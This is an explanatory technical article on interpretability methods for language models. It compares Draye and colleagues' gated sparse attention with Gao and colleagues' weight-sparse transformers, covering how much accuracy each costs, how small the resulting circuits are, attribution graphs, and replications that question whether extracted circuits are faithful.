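An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the position that is reading and a key vector $k_j$ for every position it could read from. Softmax turns the products of these vectors, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is their length), into weights $p_{ij}$. Draye and colleagues keep this step and add a gate $A_{ij}$ to each link, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

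$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_{ij}\, v_j$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the product into the probability that the gate opens. In GPT-2 the vectors have 64 entries, so the softmax scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 correspond to products of 8, 6.4 and 0.8, and the gates open with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.998 and 0.69. If the third gate closes, the weights become 0.449, 0.368 and 0. Nothing redistributes the missing 0.183, so the weights no longer sum to one. If all the gates close, the head adds nothing at that position, which is impossible with sparsemax.

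Adding a constant to every score changes the gates' opening probabilities but not the softmax weights. If training lowers all three products by 10, for example, the opening probabilities fall to 0.12, 0.03 and 0.0001. A head can therefore close its links without changing how it ranks the words.

The penalty is the expected number of open gates, $\sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, which is 2.69 for the three words before the change. Like HardKuma's length penalty, it always provides a gradient. Draye and colleagues set each gate to exactly zero or one when they run the model, and use Gumbel-Softmax to approximate the gates' gradient.

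Training minimises the penalty while holding the average next-token loss at or below a target $\tau$ close to the original model's loss:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau)$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $A_l$ are the gates in layer $l$. As in DiffMask, Lagrangian relaxation adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the model near its limit. In the OLMo run, the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure towards sparsity eased automatically until the model recovered.

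The constraint covers only the average loss, so a distillation term also trains the sparse model to imitate the original model's output.

### Why they reject a fixed number of links

A simpler rule would keep the $k$ largest weights for each position and set the others to zero. Draye and colleagues object that a good $k$ is hard to choose, and that setting it too low harms the model. Their more basic objection is that the rule gives every head the same number of links whatever the text. Some heads may need several links and others none, but even $k = 1$ forces every head to attend to something.

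Applying top-k attention to the original models sharply reduced their performance. This shows that they spread useful information over many links, but it isn't a fair test of top-k attention, because those models weren't trained with it. A model retrained with top-k attention would be the right comparison.

### How many links remain

The table converts the percentages into counts. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a 64-token sequence has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 possible links per head, and 0.22% of that is about 4.6.

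| | Sequence length | Original loss | Target loss | Active links (%) | Links per head | Links per head and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 | 578 | 1.1 |

If the percentages refer instead to the full grid, the counts double, giving about 9 links per head for GPT-2. Its full grid has 4,096 cells, including the impossible links to later tokens.

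GPT-2 has 144 heads, so the retrained model uses about 660 of roughly 300,000 links for the whole sequence, or ten per token, which is few enough for a person to inspect. A top-1 rule would keep 64 links per head, far more than the retrained model does, so most of GPT-2's heads must attend to nothing at most positions. OLMo keeps a similar percentage of links, but its sequences are eight times as long, so it keeps about one link per head and token, as many as a top-1 rule would. With 1,024 heads, that comes to more than 1,100 links into each token.

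In a preliminary experiment with longer texts, Draye and colleagues retrained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a window of 8,192 tokens and kept about 0.4% of its links, which is around 16 links per token in each head at the full length. Keeping a constant percentage of links therefore doesn't keep the explanation short as texts grow.

### What the retraining costs in accuracy

The higher targets correspond to a rise in perplexity of about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. OLMo's scores on several standard benchmarks also stayed close to the original model's. In the long-text experiment, the sparse LLaMA scored 91.9% at finding a planted item and 92.2% at retrieving a passkey, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for a dense version with the same extra training. (Here "dense" means an ordinary model without the sparsity constraint.)

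That experiment comes closest to measuring the drop in accuracy as defined at the outset, since the two models differ only in the constraint. The retrained GPT-2 and OLMo are instead compared with the original models, which didn't receive the additional training. Retraining took a week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo on one H100 graphics card. With the same additional training, a soft-attention GPT-2 might have ended well below 3.48, so the difference of 0.02 may understate the drop in accuracy.

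### Smaller circuits

In a toy experiment, Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention. Each had one head per layer, and both gave correct sums. The ordinary model spread its attention over almost all positions. In the sparse model, the first layer attended to the digits that had to be added, and the second attended to the carry only when there was one.

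They used activation patching to look for circuits in the language models. This means running the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, copying one head's activations from one run into the other, and measuring how much the preference for the correct answer shifts. They ranked the heads by this effect, kept only the top ones active, and counted how many it took to recover 90% of the model's original preference.

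On a copying task, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads, while the sparse version needed nine. Most of the other tasks are standard in circuit research. In one, the model has to complete "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" with "John", and in another it has to complete "from the year 1363 to 13" with a number above 63. On these standard tasks, and on a task for OLMo about documenting program code, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

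Much of the reduction in links follows from the retraining itself, because the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer active links than the original, so any circuit inside it has to be small. The model's ability to still perform the tasks with so few links is more informative. The number of heads is a better measure of simplification, and it shows a smaller gain. The comparison of heads may also favour the sparse model somewhat, because in the paper's first version the researchers froze unused heads at zero in the sparse model and at their average activation in the original, though they also compared the two methods.

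Sparse gates also removed much of the misleading attention to the first token. That token receives a large share of attention in most layers of the original GPT-2, but in the sparse version it receives attention mainly in the first three layers and almost none from the sixth layer on. This is probably because idle heads no longer have to assign their attention weight to some token.

### Attribution graphs

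Heads and links show where information moves but not what it is about. To study both, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and the sparse GPT-2. A cross-layer transcoder imitates a model's feed-forward layers using thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph then shows how strongly each feature influences the others and the output.

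When two features belong to different words, the influence between them has to pass through attention. To trace that influence, the researchers blocked one component at a time in the calculation and measured how much of it disappeared. Closed links carry no influence, so they could skip nearly all the links in the sparse model, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes. Averaged over ten graphs, 90% of the influence in the sparse model passed through 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2.

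For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" promote the answer "small". In the sparse model, five links in late layers carry 80% of this influence, all from the position of "large" to the last position. Features for "opposite" and "large" shape the keys of these links. In the original model, the influence is spread across more than forty heads.

These graphs describe the transcoder's approximation of the model, which can be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps in that circuit with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. The same error could make a deeper circuit look like five parallel links. It is less likely to explain why the sparse model's graph is simpler, since both versions of GPT-2 had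 transcoders of the same design.

### Whether the circuit belongs to the original model

Sparse retraining weakens the claim that a self-explaining architecture can't be applied to a trained model. The sparse model can start from the pretrained parameters, and after retraining it keeps most of the original's performance. But retraining changes the parameters, while DiffMask leaves them fixed. Training adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters, and in OLMo it learned corrections to the attention and feed-forward matrices. The sparse links therefore explain the retrained model, and researchers have to test whether they also describe the original.

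Draye and colleagues write that they want to reorganise the computation rather than preserve the original circuit, and they measured how much of that circuit survived in GPT-2. On the tasks with names and years, about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the original and sparse models. They also compared each sparse head's active links with the same number of the original head's strongest links, over 300 text sequences. Only 5–10% of the links matched, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

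Even the overlap between heads should be interpreted carefully. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense transformers and sparse ones, with most parameters set to zero, to predict steps in short logical proofs. The overlap between dense and sparse circuits was high when they compared the ten top-ranked heads, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap was low, sometimes close to chance. A GPT-2 with many inactive heads could easily have such ties too, if the list of top heads includes more heads than are active.

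Before applying a finding about the retrained model to the original, researchers would have to compare the two models on the inputs the finding concerns. The models should give nearly the same next-token probabilities, including when both are wrong. Similar average losses don't establish this, just as similar accuracy didn't establish it for Dutta and colleagues' compressed models.

If the sparse model's circuit is also the original's, the same interventions should have similar effects in both models. For example, if five links carry the influence of "large" in the sparse GPT-2, blocking the same links in the original should lower the probability of "small" more than blocking five others. This test is easy to set up because retraining starts from the original parameters, so every head has a counterpart, although its role may have changed. If the test fails, the original uses a different route.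 One could also retrain the model several times with different random seeds and compare the circuits. If they differ, they can't all be the original's circuit, unless the original contains several redundant routes.

### Sparse parameters instead of sparse attention

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of a model's parameters to zero in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but kept attention soft. Unlike attention weights, parameters stay fixed after training, so a parameter of zero removes a connection for every input.

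Researchers at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every parameter matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 is non-zero. They also limited non-zero activations to about a quarter of the total at each location.

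For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single entries in the vectors that pass between components) that could still do the task with all the others fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

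1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where it selects the matching mark.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. One of its heads attends almost equally to every token and computes the average number of opening brackets. Sparse attention weights would not help here, because the average depends on attention being spread evenly. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

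That result also shows that a sparse model can lead to a testable prediction about a dense one. It doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets the same way, since a different method could fail on the same inputs.

Making a model interpretable through sparse parameters has much greater drawbacks than doing so through sparse attention. In a model of a given size, setting more parameters to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero parameters fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. A sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of equal ability, partly because graphics processors gain little from scattered zeros, a problem sparse attention shares. Gao and colleagues therefore think such models are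 unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention or feed-forward block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

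Training rewards accurate conversion of activations between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also uses hybrid runs, in which one model processes the text up to some block, a bridge converts the activations, and the other model finishes the computation. The output should match that of the dense model alone. This is stricter than matching only the models' final outputs, because the two models have to agree at every stage. Training on every possible mixture of blocks would take too many runs, so the researchers used only mixtures with a single switch between models.

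They then tested whether a change in the sparse model had the expected effect in the dense one. In the quotation-mark task, they chose a channel that encodes the type of mark, computed how it differs between single and double marks, and used the bridge to convert this difference. Adding the result to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string steeply raised the probability of a single closing mark. In another task, the model has to write a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". A similar change raised the probability of a colon after "return True", though less steeply.

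Interventions like these are needed to test whether a finding from the sparse model also holds in the dense one, but there are only two of them, on four-layer models, with channels that the researchers chose by hand. They show that the dense model responds to the converted signal, but not that it computes the signal with the same circuit.

Gao and colleagues also report that the same tokens are hard to predict for dense and sparse models. The two kinds of model have losses on individual tokens that are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models with different random seeds. But even two dense models with different seeds may need different explanations, so this correlation does not justify applying an explanation of one model to another.

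### Replication and criticism

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main result on models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks about pronouns, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

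Drori's main finding, however, is that the extracted circuits can misrepresent even the sparse model they come from. He tested the search procedure on a nonsense task the model had never learned, writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Part of a circuit found for a real task may therefore also be an artifact of the search.

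One of the pronoun circuits left out the attention pattern. In the full model, the last token attends strongly to the name, but in the extracted circuit the head attends equally to all tokens. The circuit still works because the search kept only channels that are almost inactive except at names. Other nodes changed meaning once the rest of the network was removed.

Some circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. Drori searched 100 times for a circuit that picks the right pronoun in sentences with one male and one female name, and 77 of the searches reached the required loss. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the extracted circuits gave it a probability of almost zero. These circuits used a shortcut that works only when the genders differ.

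Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He froze unused nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but he concedes that using averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly harms performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but not that they play the same role in the isolated circuit. They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values from other texts.

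Draye and colleagues rank heads by their measured effect instead of searching for the smallest combination that gives the right answer, so their circuits are probably less prone to this problem. But they also freeze the remaining heads, so a circuit that recovers 90% of the preference may still work differently in isolation than in the full model. Their sparse GPT-2 would be good for repeating Drori's tests, because it has few enough active links to compare the isolated circuit with the full model link by link.
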